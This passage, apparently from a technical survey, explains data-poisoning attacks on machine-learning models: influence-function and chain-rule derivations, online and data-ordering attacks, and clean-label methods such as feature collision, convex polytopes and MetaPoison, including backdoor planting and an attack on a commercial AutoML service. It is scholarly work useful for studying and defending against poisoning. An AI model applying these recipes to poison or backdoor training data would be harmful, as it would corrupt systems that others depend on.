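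On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the measurements used to check it were unreliable. When they trained the network for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily obscure the effect of removing one photograph.

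Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Two are errors of calculation: the formula is a straight-line approximation, and solvers only approximate the inverse Hessian. For most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the mismatch from the other three sources, which arise because the formula describes something other than retraining:

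- The formula starts from the trained parameters. Retraining from scratch may lead to a different minimum.
- Damping penalises any movement away from the trained parameters.
- A network that stopped early would keep changing if training resumed, even with no example removed. The formula leaves this change out.

Basu and colleagues started retraining from the already trained parameters, so the first item can't explain their low correlations. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely match the solution of a modified problem, in which the example is removed but the parameters and other predictions stay near their current values. They argue that this is good enough to find mislabelled examples or build poison. The argument is weaker for poison when the victim trains from scratch, because the modified problem concerns small changes to a network the attacker has already trained.

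Recent work still uses approximate versions of the formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses damping and a simplified Hessian with no negative curvature. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which attacks systems that learn to make decisions from recorded experience, drops the inverse Hessian and ranks training examples by the model's prediction error on them. This saves a great deal of computation, but leaving out the inverse Hessian can misjudge examples. When Koh and Liang left it out of the calculation for a model that told 1s from 7s, every training image with the target's label appeared to help, although many were harmful.

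Defenders can use the same scores to decide which examples to inspect. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates the influence of each training example on 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-scoring examples to a second filter. A defender needs only a rough ranking for this, whereas an attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel.

### The chain rule through training

The other route treats training as one long calculation. The learner applies the update rule T times, and the chain rule can differentiate the result through every update. Write S(t) for dθ(t)/dz, the effect of a small change in the poison point z on the parameters after t steps. Differentiating both sides of the update rule gives

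S(t+1) = (I − ηH(t)) S(t) − ηC(t), with S(0) = 0

I is the identity matrix, H(t) is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t, and C(t) is the rate at which that batch's gradient changes as the poison point moves. C(t) is zero if the batch contains no poison. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier exposures to the poison, and the second adds the effect of the current one. The recursion contains no matrix inverse and gives the exact derivative at whatever step training stops.

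In the one-parameter model with one example per batch, H(t) = x², and C(t) = −x for a change in the poison point's answer y. If the learner reaches the poison at the last step, changing y by one unit changes w by ηx = 0.1. If 20 clean steps follow, all with x = 1, each multiplies the effect by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The effect therefore halves roughly every seven clean steps, and after 20 it is 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.012. Raising y from 1 to 6 moves the final w by 0.5 if the poison comes last, and by about 0.06 if the 20 clean steps follow it.

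In a model with many parameters, the effect fades at a different rate in each direction. Along a direction with curvature h, a clean step multiplies the effect by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, 12% of the effect remains after 20 steps if h = 1, and 98% remains if h = 0.01. The effect never fades in a flat direction, where h = 0.

Poison can have a lasting effect on the two-parameter network that predicts uvx. If training starts at u = v = 1, one update on the poison followed by clean updates returns both parameters to 1. If it starts at u = 4 and v = 1/4, the same sequence ends near u = 1.84 and v = 0.54. The product is 1 again, so the predictions are correct, but the network is at a different point on the curve of minima and will respond differently to the next poison point.

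Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, ensure fading by requiring each update to be a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two sets of parameters closer together. Gradient descent meets this condition if the loss curves upwards in every direction and has bounded curvature, and if the learning rate is small enough, but a deep network's loss is not guaranteed to have this shape.

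Repeating the poison counteracts this fading. If every batch in the one-parameter model contains the poison and all 99 clean points, the recursion becomes S(t+1) = 0.9S(t) + 0.001. The effect then rises towards 0.01, which equals the implicit derivative, so the two methods agree when training runs to a single minimum. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a learner whose data always contain the same share of poison. Under its assumptions about how strongly the poison acts along nearly flat directions, the poison's influence grows as a power of training time.

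### Running training backwards

For a network with a million parameters and a single poison image of 784 pixels, S(t) has 784 million entries, and an attacker who computes it directly must update all of them at every step. The attacker can avoid this by working backwards, starting with the gradient of the attack's score with respect to the final parameters, which has only one entry per parameter. They then carry this gradient back through the updates one by one, just as ordinary backpropagation carries a gradient back through the layers of a network.

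The backward pass is difficult because it needs H(t) and C(t) in reverse order, and both depend on the parameters at step t. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose parameters take up about one gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times during training. Storing every version would take tens of terabytes.

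Maclaurin and colleagues proposed recomputing the earlier parameters by running training in reverse. Their learner used *momentum*, an update rule that mixes earlier gradients into each step. These steps are reversible with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds away some information at each step, and the errors grow exponentially when training is run in reverse. They therefore stored the lost digits, which took 200 times less memory than storing the parameters from every step at a common momentum setting.

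They wanted to tune learning rates and other settings, but noted that the training data can be tuned the same way. Starting from ten blank images labelled 0 to 9, they adjusted every pixel to improve a model's performance on 10,000 real digits. A poisoner can use the same derivative with the sign reversed. Later papers call this derivative a metagradient and compute it exactly for much larger training runs.

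Muñoz-González and colleagues turned the idea into an attack called back-gradient optimisation. It follows the same loop as the SVM attack, except that the attacker trains the model for a fixed number of steps and then works backwards through them to find which way to move the poison point. Each move still needs a full simulated training run. To reduce the work, the researchers optimised one poison point at a time.

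Their published algorithm reverses plain gradient descent only approximately. To recover θ(t−1) from θ(t), it adds back the gradient at θ(t), although the learner had subtracted the gradient at θ(t−1). In the one-parameter model with η = 0.1, a forward step leaves 90% of the distance to the best fit, and the reverse step multiplies that remaining distance by 1.1, which recovers 99% of the original. After 60 reversed steps, the reconstructed starting point is 55% as far from the best fit as the real one. The error is harmless in that model because its Hessian is the same everywhere. A neural network's Hessian changes with its parameters, so the attacker could compute the wrong slope.

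Maclaurin and colleagues found that training became chaotic at high learning rates. The derivative was still correct for infinitely small changes but no longer predicted the effect of changes large enough to be useful, a problem that reversal does not solve.

### Spam, ransomware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked a spam filter and a detector for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They tested the attack on two linear classifiers and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. Each training set had 100 examples, and the attacker knew all of them. With 15% poisoned data, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

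They also tested whether poison transferred between models when the attacker knew the training data but not the learning algorithm. Poison made against one linear classifier worked about equally well against the other and did less, but still noticeable, damage to the network. Poison made against the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. The choice of surrogate model therefore mattered even when the attacker knew the data exactly.

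On handwritten digits, the attack nearly doubled the error of a ten-class logistic regression model with less than 6% of the training data poisoned, and did much more harm than random label flips. A version meant to make the model misread 8s as 3s raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% with less than 4% poisoned. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so these results are not evidence about deep networks.

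The only test on a deeper network was much less successful. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, training all its layers on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poison images raised its error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, ten poison images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to only 2.1%. Poison made against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and poison made against the convolutional network harmed logistic regression no more than random flips did. Goldblum and colleagues overlook this experiment when they say the method was applied only to a single-layer network.

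The paper suggests that deep networks may resist small amounts of poison better than simpler models do. The experiment can't rule out the other explanation, that the attack was weak. It covered one architecture, three digit classes and a poison fraction of about 1%, and the attacker optimised the images one at a time with an approximate derivative.

### What each route requires

| Knowledge | Influence functions | Chain rule through training |
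|---|---|---|
| Training data | Needed | Needed |
| Architecture and loss | Needed | Needed |
| Trained parameters | Needed, but the attacker can recompute them if there is only one minimum | The simulated run produces them |
| Learning rate, update rule and number of steps | Not needed at a single minimum | Needed |
| Starting parameters | Not needed at a single minimum | Needed |
| Order of examples | Not needed at a single minimum | Needed, unless each batch is the whole training set |

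The dogs-and-fish attacker could easily get most of this knowledge. The frozen network was public, and the last layer had one best fit, which anyone with the 1,800 images could recompute. If the victim trains the whole network, the attacker no longer knows which minimum the victim will reach.

Muñoz-González and colleagues leave the starting parameters out of their definition of perfect knowledge, although the derivative for a neural network depends on them. The derivative does not depend on the order of examples, but only because their simulated learner uses the whole training set at every step.

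An attacker who cannot predict a particular run could try to predict the average over many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains models with different random choices and applies the recursion to each. It successfully predicts how removing some of the data changes the distribution of results across runs. An attacker could use the same calculation to look for poison that works for most starting points and data orders, but would have to simulate training many times.

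## 2017–2023: attacking a model while it is being trained

An attacker who prepares all the poison before training starts has to predict the whole run, but one who can watch the run needs to predict only the next update and can correct any mistake at the following one. Systems that learn continuously from their users offer this opportunity. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an attacker who wants to mislead a recommender system and does so by generating fake clicks, observing how the system responds and choosing the next clicks accordingly.

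*Optimal control* is the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) applied it to poisoning. The *state* of the system is the learner's current parameters θ(t), the *control* is the next training example, which the attacker chooses, and the law of motion is the update rule. The attacker looks for the sequence of examples with the lowest total cost. This usually consists of a running cost for the effort of preparing each example and a terminal cost that depends on how far the final model is from what the attacker wants.

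Attacks on a fixed training set, such as Mei and Zhu's, are the one-step special case, where the control is the entire training set. Zhu warns that the new formulation does not make the problem easy to solve, because the law of motion is usually highly nonlinear and the attacker may not fully know it.

### Choosing the next example

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in helpful teachers. Their learner takes one gradient step on each example, and the teacher wants its parameters w to reach a target w\* as quickly as possible. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the chosen example at the current parameters. The squared distance to the target after the update is

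‖w(t+1) − w\*‖² = ‖w(t) − w\*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w(t) − w\*, g⟩

The angle brackets are an inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The teacher cannot change the first term on the right, so the best example is the one that minimises

η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w(t) − w\*, g⟩

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the *difficulty* of the example, because the gradient is large when the learner gets the example badly wrong. They call the inner product its *usefulness*, because it is large when the update points towards the target. A difficult example causes a large step, which may overshoot the target or pass to one side of it. The rule therefore tends to select easy examples at the start, when gradients are large, and harder ones later.

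The equation is true for any target w\*, even a bad model, so an attacker can put in parameters that misclassify spam and select examples in the same way. Correctly labelled examples mostly push a learner towards accurate parameters, so the attacker will usually have to invent examples or labels. Selecting examples with this equation is called *iterative machine teaching*, and *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (2021) describes a version in which the teacher makes up the labels.

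### Five labels

Suppose an attacker controls the labels in the one-parameter model. Every example has x = 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and w starts at its correct value of 1. The attacker wants w to be 3. A single label of 21 would move w to 3 in one step, but the learner rejects any label above 6.

At the first step, a label of 6 gives g = 1 − 6 = −5, and the quantity to minimise is 0.01 × 25 − 0.2 × (−2) × (−5) = −1.75. A label of 4 gives only −1.11. The rule therefore picks 6, and it continues to do so until w is close to 3. Each update closes a tenth of the gap between w and 6, so

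w(t) = 6 − 5(0.9)ᵗ

This gives 1.5, 1.95, 2.36, 2.72 and 3.05, so w passes 3 at step five. To land on exactly 3, the attacker lowers the fifth label to 5.52. Once the attacker stops, clean examples pull w back towards 1. The long-run average of w equals the average label, so an attacker using labels of 6 would have to supply 40% of all later examples to keep w at 3 on average.

An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate can make up for it by watching the model as it trains. Suppose the rate is 0.02. An attacker who believes it is 0.1 and can't see w will stop after sending five labels of 6, which move w only to 1.48. One who can see w will keep sending 6s until w passes 3, at step 26.

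### Teachers who know less

Liu and colleagues call the teacher in the selection rule *omniscient* because it knows the learner's features, model, loss and update rule, and sees the parameters at every step. If it can also create examples, the number it needs to bring the learner within ε of the target grows only as log(1/ε) for a broad class of convex losses. Each halving of the remaining error therefore requires about the same number of extra examples.

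Liu and colleagues also designed teachers for cases where the learner's parameters are hidden. One has access only to the learner's outputs. It replaces an example's usefulness with the loss at the current parameters minus the loss at the target, which for a convex loss never exceeds the true usefulness. An attacker could use the same bound, since it holds for any target. Another teacher, the *imitation teacher*, represents examples with different features from the learner's. It trains its own model to reproduce the learner's outputs and selects examples using that model, a surrogate that is updated as teaching proceeds.

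On handwritten digits, the imitation teacher sped up learning almost as much as the omniscient one. The output-only teacher did poorly on an SVM when the teacher and learner used different features. A follow-up, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), studies this mismatch further. These results are encouraging for attackers with incomplete knowledge, but the experiments tested only teaching, with good models as targets that ordinary training would have approached anyway.

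### Poisoning a stream known in advance

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied attacks on linear classifiers that update once on each example as it arrives, and distinguished two goals. In a *semi-online* attack, the attacker cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream, which might then be used without further training. In a *fully online* attack, the classifier is in use throughout the stream, for example to predict stock prices, and the attacker tries to maximise the total damage across all steps.

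Their attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, as well as the training algorithm, its settings and any defence. The attacker may change up to K examples, but every feature has to stay between −1 and 1. The chain rule through training gives the effect of each example on the final classifier, so most of the remaining difficulty is in deciding which positions to attack. There are far too many combinations to try them all, and Wang and Chaudhuri tested three shortcuts:

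- The *incremental* attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example currently has the largest gradient.
- The *interval* attack tries blocks of K consecutive examples and keeps the best block.
- The *teach-and-reinforce* attack changes examples at the start of the stream to teach the wrong classifier, then changes others at regular intervals to maintain it.

They also had to change the attacker's objective. Maximising the loss on held-out examples can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label, so they reversed all the labels in the held-out set and had the attacker minimise the loss on the reversed labels.

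The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including spam and handwritten digits. The incremental and interval attacks were generally best for semi-online goals, and teach-and-reinforce was best for fully online ones. On every dataset except a simple synthetic one, the attacks were highly effective and did more damage than an SVM-style attack that ignored the order of the stream. Knowing the order therefore helped the attacker, although the experiments did not test an attacker who had the order slightly wrong.

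The best positions depended on the learning rate. The semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream when the rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the start when it fell quickly. The one-parameter model behaves the same way. At a constant rate, the effect of early labels fades, so the last one matters most. If the rate is 0.25/t at step t, the first of 100 labels matters about 34 times as much as the last.

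Learners whose learning rates fell quickly were the easiest to attack, and semi-online attacks seemed easier than fully online ones. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that in both cases the classifier depends too heavily on a few examples. They suggest averaging the classifiers from many steps but did not test this defense. Other researchers have since proved limits on what some online attackers can achieve.

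### Planning without knowing the future

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker can see the data stream before it arrives, which few attackers can do. Its attacker sits between the data source and the learner, and can alter each example as it passes.

| | Does the attacker know it? |
|---|---|
| Update rule and starting parameters | Yes |
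| Current parameters | Yes |
| Examples that have already arrived | Yes |
| Examples still to come | No |
| Distribution that the examples come from | No, but the attacker can estimate it |

At each step the attacker pays a running cost:

g = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to the example)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with staying close to the clean data. The attacker multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less, and wants to minimise the expected sum of these discounted costs.

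The attack works as follows:

1. Estimate the data distribution from the examples seen so far.
2. Draw an imaginary sequence of future examples from this estimate.
3. Simulate the learner on that sequence, and find the changes that give the lowest total cost.
4. Apply only the change to the current example, discard the rest of the plan, and start again when the next example arrives.

Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Because the attacker replans at every step, a bad guess about the future does little lasting harm.

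Zhang and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which the attacker learns by trial and error how to alter any example given the learner's current parameters. This does not require a formula for the update rule, so in principle it suits an attacker who doesn't know it. In the experiments, the trials ran for 24 hours in a simulation of the learner. But an attacker who did not know the update rule would need a copy of the learner to practise on or, as Zhu puts it, some way to probe the real one.

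### What ignorance of the data costs

Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much the attacker loses by planning with an estimated distribution. Let C be the largest possible running cost in a single step, and let ε be the total absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities. Then the extra cost is at most

γCε / (1 − γ)²

The bound is proportional to ε, so a better estimate always tightens it, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the value Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, it equals 9,900Cε. An attack's total cost can't exceed C/(1 − γ) = 100C anyway, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. They also give a version for data drawn from a finite set. With 1,000 distinct examples, the attacker would have to observe more than 13 million draws before that version guaranteed anything with 95% confidence.

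In practice the attacks needed far less data. In one experiment, the learner sorted numbers into two clusters whose true centres were −1 and 1. Its estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and 3. The table gives the total cost over 500 steps.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
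| Knows the whole stream in advance | 1,256 |

The *greedy* attacker minimises only the cost of the current step. It made small, low-cost changes to each example, but these never moved the centres far enough. The planning attacker made large, high-cost changes at first, then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. Knowing the future reduced the cost by less than a further 1%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten real datasets, five with logistic regression and five with clustering, giving the planning attackers 1,000 examples before the attack began. An attacker planning 80 steps ahead did as well as the one who knew the whole stream on all seven datasets where they tried it. On the other three, which have many features, they could plan only 20 steps ahead, and reinforcement learning did better. The greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack on all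 ten datasets.

This is good evidence that an attacker does not need to know future data. It is weaker evidence about the other requirements, because the attacker knew the update rule, saw the exact parameters at every step, and could alter every example. The models were also small, as Zhang and colleagues reduced any dataset with more than 30 features to 30.

### A better greedy attack and a sudden collapse

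Greedy attacks did so badly in these tests because a greedy attacker counts only a change's effect on the next step. In the one-parameter model, a shift in w shrinks by only a tenth at each clean step, so its total effect over all later steps is ten times its effect on the next one. The greedy attacker therefore underestimates the benefit of a large change and decides against it.

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) corrected this by giving the next step's cost a larger weight. In its linear model, the right weight for large batches is the number of input features divided by the learning rate, which was 50 at the paper's settings. The greedy attacker then performed almost as well as one who knew the entire stream, and used much less computation than reinforcement learning. These results are not exactly comparable with those from 2019, because the earlier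 attacker altered inputs rather than labels.

They analysed the attack in a *teacher-student* model, a standard simplification in which one model, the teacher, generates the correct labels and another, the student, learns from them. The attacker shifts each label part of the way towards the output of a third model, the target. A number C sets how costly such shifts are, so a small C means a strong attack. When the batches are very large and both models are linear, the student's parameters settle at

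w = w(teacher) + (w(target) − w(teacher)) / (1 + C)

The parameters therefore move smoothly towards the target as the attack gets stronger, but accuracy drops abruptly. Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every prediction, so the target is the teacher with all its signs changed. The formula then gives w = w(teacher) × (C − 1)/(C + 1). At C = 1.1, the student's parameters are about 5% of their proper size but still have the right signs, so every classification is correct. At C = 0.9, the signs are wrong, and so is every classification. A defender who monitored only accuracy would have no warning, but one who also monitored the outputs would see them shrink well before accuracy collapsed.

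Smaller batches help an attacker who has to apply the same proportional shift to every label in a batch. At C = 1, the greedy attack moves the student halfway to the target with very large batches, 55% of the way with ten examples per batch, and 75% with one. An attacker who can choose a separate shift for each example can move the student 75% of the way at any batch size. Access to the data matters more than batch size, because an attacker who can alter only a tenth of each large batch needs an attack ten times as strong to cause the collapse.

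Margiotta and colleagues saw the same drop in accuracy on real images. They attacked logistic regression and a small convolutional network that told 1s from 7s, and two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, that told cats from dogs. The larger networks were pretrained, and only their last layer was updated during the attack. Only the small convolutional network updated several layers, and its result comes from single runs. The experiments therefore don't show how sharply accuracy would drop in a large network that updates all its parameters.

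### Changing only the order

All these attackers alter examples or choose them with a particular target in mind. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a model with clean data by controlling the order in which the model receives it.

They start by expanding one pass through N batches in powers of the learning rate. Let g(j) and H(j) be the gradient and Hessian of batch j at the parameters θ where the pass begins. The parameters at the end are

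θ − η Σⱼ g(j) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ H(j)g(k) + smaller terms

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it multiplies each batch's Hessian by the gradients of the batches that came before it. In the one-parameter model, starting from w = 1, training on y = 1 and then y = 6 gives w = 1.5, while the reverse order gives w = 1.45. The difference is 0.05, or η² times 5, which matches the formula.

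Computing the order that maximises this term would take a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues used a shortcut. The attacker leaves the first pass through the data unchanged, but records the examples and trains a small surrogate model on them. After that, the attacker ranks the examples by their loss on the surrogate and delivers them in an order based on that ranking, such as from lowest loss to highest. This disrupts training because gradient descent relies on each batch being a roughly random sample, so that its gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient of the whole dataset, and sorted batches are not random samples.

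The table shows the range of test accuracy over four orderings, with batches of 32. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Reordering whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Regrouping examples into new batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

These figures come from the best pass in each run. For the regrouping attacks, that was the first pass, before the attack began, and the image classifiers performed close to random guessing in almost all later passes.

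Reordering whole batches does less damage than the table suggests. In those runs, the attacker replayed the batches recorded in the first pass. When the attacker instead reordered newly drawn batches in each pass, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 2 percentage points, so most of the damage probably came from repeating the same batches. Regrouping remained much more effective on newly drawn data, where one attack still kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at or below 35%.

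A short attack can also have a long effect. Shumailov and colleagues interfered with only the tenth pass of a run and trained normally afterwards. In the worst case, where each batch contained a single class, the model had not fully recovered 90 passes later. More recent evidence suggests the effect is weaker when the attacker controls very little of the order. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a short adversarial sequence selected from 60,000 training examples and found a modest loss of accuracy over the first few passes, but the model continued to learn.

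Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then samples 300 batches of ordinary images and sends the learner the one whose gradient is closest. This goes beyond reordering, because the attacker can repeat some images and leave others out. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern covering the image and the attacker could inspect the model, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images, compared with over 99% for ordinary poison and 10% for random guessing. With only a surrogate model, it worked on 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size, and the results varied widely between target classes. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, worked on only 34% of images with access to the model and on 18% or fewer without it.

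Shumailov and colleagues call their main attacker black-box because the attacker has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. But the attacker must control part of the system that delivers data to the model, such as the operating system, the disk, the storage network or the code that draws random samples. This is a much deeper intrusion than posting images online for someone to collect. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, so a defender would have to check the order in which the data reaches the model. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from.

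## 2018–2021: making a deep network misclassify one chosen input

Most attackers cannot intercept a data feed or watch a model's parameters change, so they have to finish the poison before training starts. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed a series of clean-label attacks for this situation. The attacker picks one image, the *target*, and wants a network trained on the poisoned data to put it in a particular wrong class without any change to the image.

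An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. A deep network can fit almost any training set, so it would learn the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker needs images that a person would still label correctly but that affect training in much the same way as the mislabelled target.

### Colliding with the target

In most image classifiers, all the layers except the last turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its *features*. The last layer separates the classes with linear boundaries in feature space. A victim may freeze the feature layers and train only the last one, as in Koh and Liang's dogs-and-fish experiment.

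Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked this arrangement with a method called *feature collision*. Suppose the target t is a picture of a fish, and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

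The first term is small when x has the same features as the fish, and the second is small when x looks like the dog. The number β sets the balance between them. The algorithm starts from b and alternates between a gradient step that lowers the first term and a step that moves x part of the way back towards b.

The poisoned image looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", but its features are almost the same as those of the fish. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary has to rotate to put this image on the dog side. The fish's features are so close to the image's that the fish usually ends up on that side too.

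Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on Koh and Liang's task. Adding a single poison image worked for all 1,099 targets they tried, whereas Koh and Liang had succeeded on 57% of theirs by altering one image. The poisoned networks misclassified the targets with a median confidence of 99.6%, while overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The attacker also needed less knowledge, because the attack required access to the frozen network but not to the training data.

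The attack's 100% success rate was partly due to the task. The last layer had 2,048 weights and the victim had only 1,801 training images, so the layer could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that this rate is not possible in general.

A single poison image failed when the victim retrained every layer. The test used a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 and a poison image of a frog whose features nearly matched those of an airplane. Further training barely moved the decision boundary in the last layer. It changed the earlier layers until the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed among those of the other airplanes. Feature collision exploits a flaw in the earlier layers, which give a picture of a frog the features of an airplane. Training on that picture with the label "frog" tends to correct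 the flaw if those layers can change.

Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison image, at 30% opacity, and used 50 poison images made from different originals. This made it harder for the network to separate all of them from the target. The network misclassified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. When the targets were airplanes, the attack worked on 53% of those chosen at random and on 70% of those the network had been least confident about before the attack. Calling the poison images clean-label is a stretch at 30% opacity, although Shafahi and colleagues argue that a labeller would often miss the overlay on such small images.

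Even this victim started from the parameters that the attacker had used to make the poison. A victim who trains from scratch learns different features, which do not yet exist when the attacker makes the poison. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tested feature collision against networks trained from scratch and recorded no successes at any poison fraction.

### Surrounding the target

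Feature collision also breaks down when the attacker does not have the victim's exact feature layers, because two images with similar features in one network may have quite different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed the requirement. Their *convex polytope* attack does not need any poison image to be close to the target. It places several poison images around the target so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

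f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + … + c_k f(x_k), where the weights c are not negative and add up to 1

If the target's features are a weighted average of the poison images' features, any linear classifier that puts all the poison images in one class must put the target there too. Suppose two poison images have features (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the target has features (0, 0). The target is one unit from each poison image but halfway between them, so its score is the average of theirs, which is positive if both scores are positive. A single poison image at (0, 0.1) would be ten times closer, but a boundary could still pass between it and the target.

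The attacker does not know the victim's features, so Zhu and colleagues optimised the poison against 18 surrogate networks at once and allowed different weights c for each. They also used *dropout*, switching off random units in each surrogate at every step, which imitates a larger collection of networks. The victim fine-tuned the last layer on 500 images, five of them poison. Feature collision against the same surrogates never succeeded more than half the time, while the polytope attack reached or approached 50% success against most victims, including two whose architectures the attacker had not used.

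When the victim retrained all its layers, the polytope attack almost always failed too. Applying the polytope condition to features at several depths of the network raised success above 60% for architectures among the surrogates, but the poison rarely transferred to GoogLeNet, which was built differently. These victims still started from networks trained on clean data. A later variant, Bullseye Polytope (2020), is designed to centre the poison images around the target in feature space, so the target can shift further before it falls outside them.

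### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, by Huang and colleagues, returned to the bilevel problem instead of designing a particular arrangement of features. It differentiates through only two training steps, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues had differentiated through a whole simulated training run, with little success on a deep network.

Let L(θ) be the ordinary training loss on a batch that contains poison, and let L_adv(θ) be the *adversarial loss*, which is low when the network puts the target in the attacker's chosen class. Starting from parameters θ(0), the attacker computes

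θ(1) = θ(0) − η∇L(θ(0))
θ(2) = θ(1) − η∇L(θ(1))

and then finds how L_adv(θ(2)) changes with each pixel of the poison. The result depends heavily on θ(0), as it did in the two-parameter network described earlier. A victim who trains for 200 passes through the data, or *epochs*, meets each poison image 200 times with different parameters each time, and the attacker knows none of them in advance.

Huang and colleagues therefore made the poison on 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training:

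1. Train the surrogates from random starting parameters and stop each one at a different epoch, so that some have barely begun and the most advanced has had about 24 epochs.
2. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for two steps on data that include the current poison, and record its adversarial loss.
3. Average the losses over all the copies and differentiate the average with respect to the poison pixels.
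4. Change the pixels to lower this average, and cut back any change that exceeds the permitted size.
5. Discard the copies and train the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean data. If a surrogate has passed the final epoch, restart it from new random parameters.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 60 rounds.

Staggering the surrogates stops the poison from depending on one stage of training. Early in training the network has hardly separated the classes, while later it already fits most images, so a pixel change that helps the attacker at one stage may do nothing at another. Poison made on a single surrogate suited that network at that epoch and did not work on new ones. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates helps the poison work on networks with new starting parameters, and raised the success rate from 51% to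 60% in one comparison.

Huang and colleagues look ahead only two training steps, although the victim takes tens of thousands. To justify this, they cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from ignoring earlier steps shrinks exponentially as the look-ahead gets longer. They also argue that an exact derivative for one simulated run would fit the poison too closely to that run. In their tests, one step was too few, two to nine steps did about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

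The poison can also succeed without changing the target's class within two steps. In one experiment, improving the poison lowered the average adversarial loss after the look-ahead from about 9 to about 4, but the attack succeeds only when the loss is below zero. Many victim models still misclassified the target by the end of training, because small effects in the same direction had accumulated.

### What MetaPoison achieved

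In MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues could change each pixel value by up to 8 and also shift the colours slightly. The attack reached 100% success against a victim who fine-tuned all the layers of a known network. It used about 25 poison images among 50,000 and did not blend a copy of the target into them.

The more important test was against networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides both the architecture and the training settings, poisoning 0.5% of the images changed the target's predicted class in just over 15% of runs.

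Two choices in these experiments probably helped the attacker. Most victims trained without *data augmentation*, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images. Adding it reduced the attack's success somewhat. The attackers also made 5,000 poison images together and then gave the victim a random subset. A subset of 500 worked better than 500 images made as a complete set, so the poison fraction understates how much the attacker had to prepare. This also means that an attacker can tolerate losing most of the poison before it reaches the victim.

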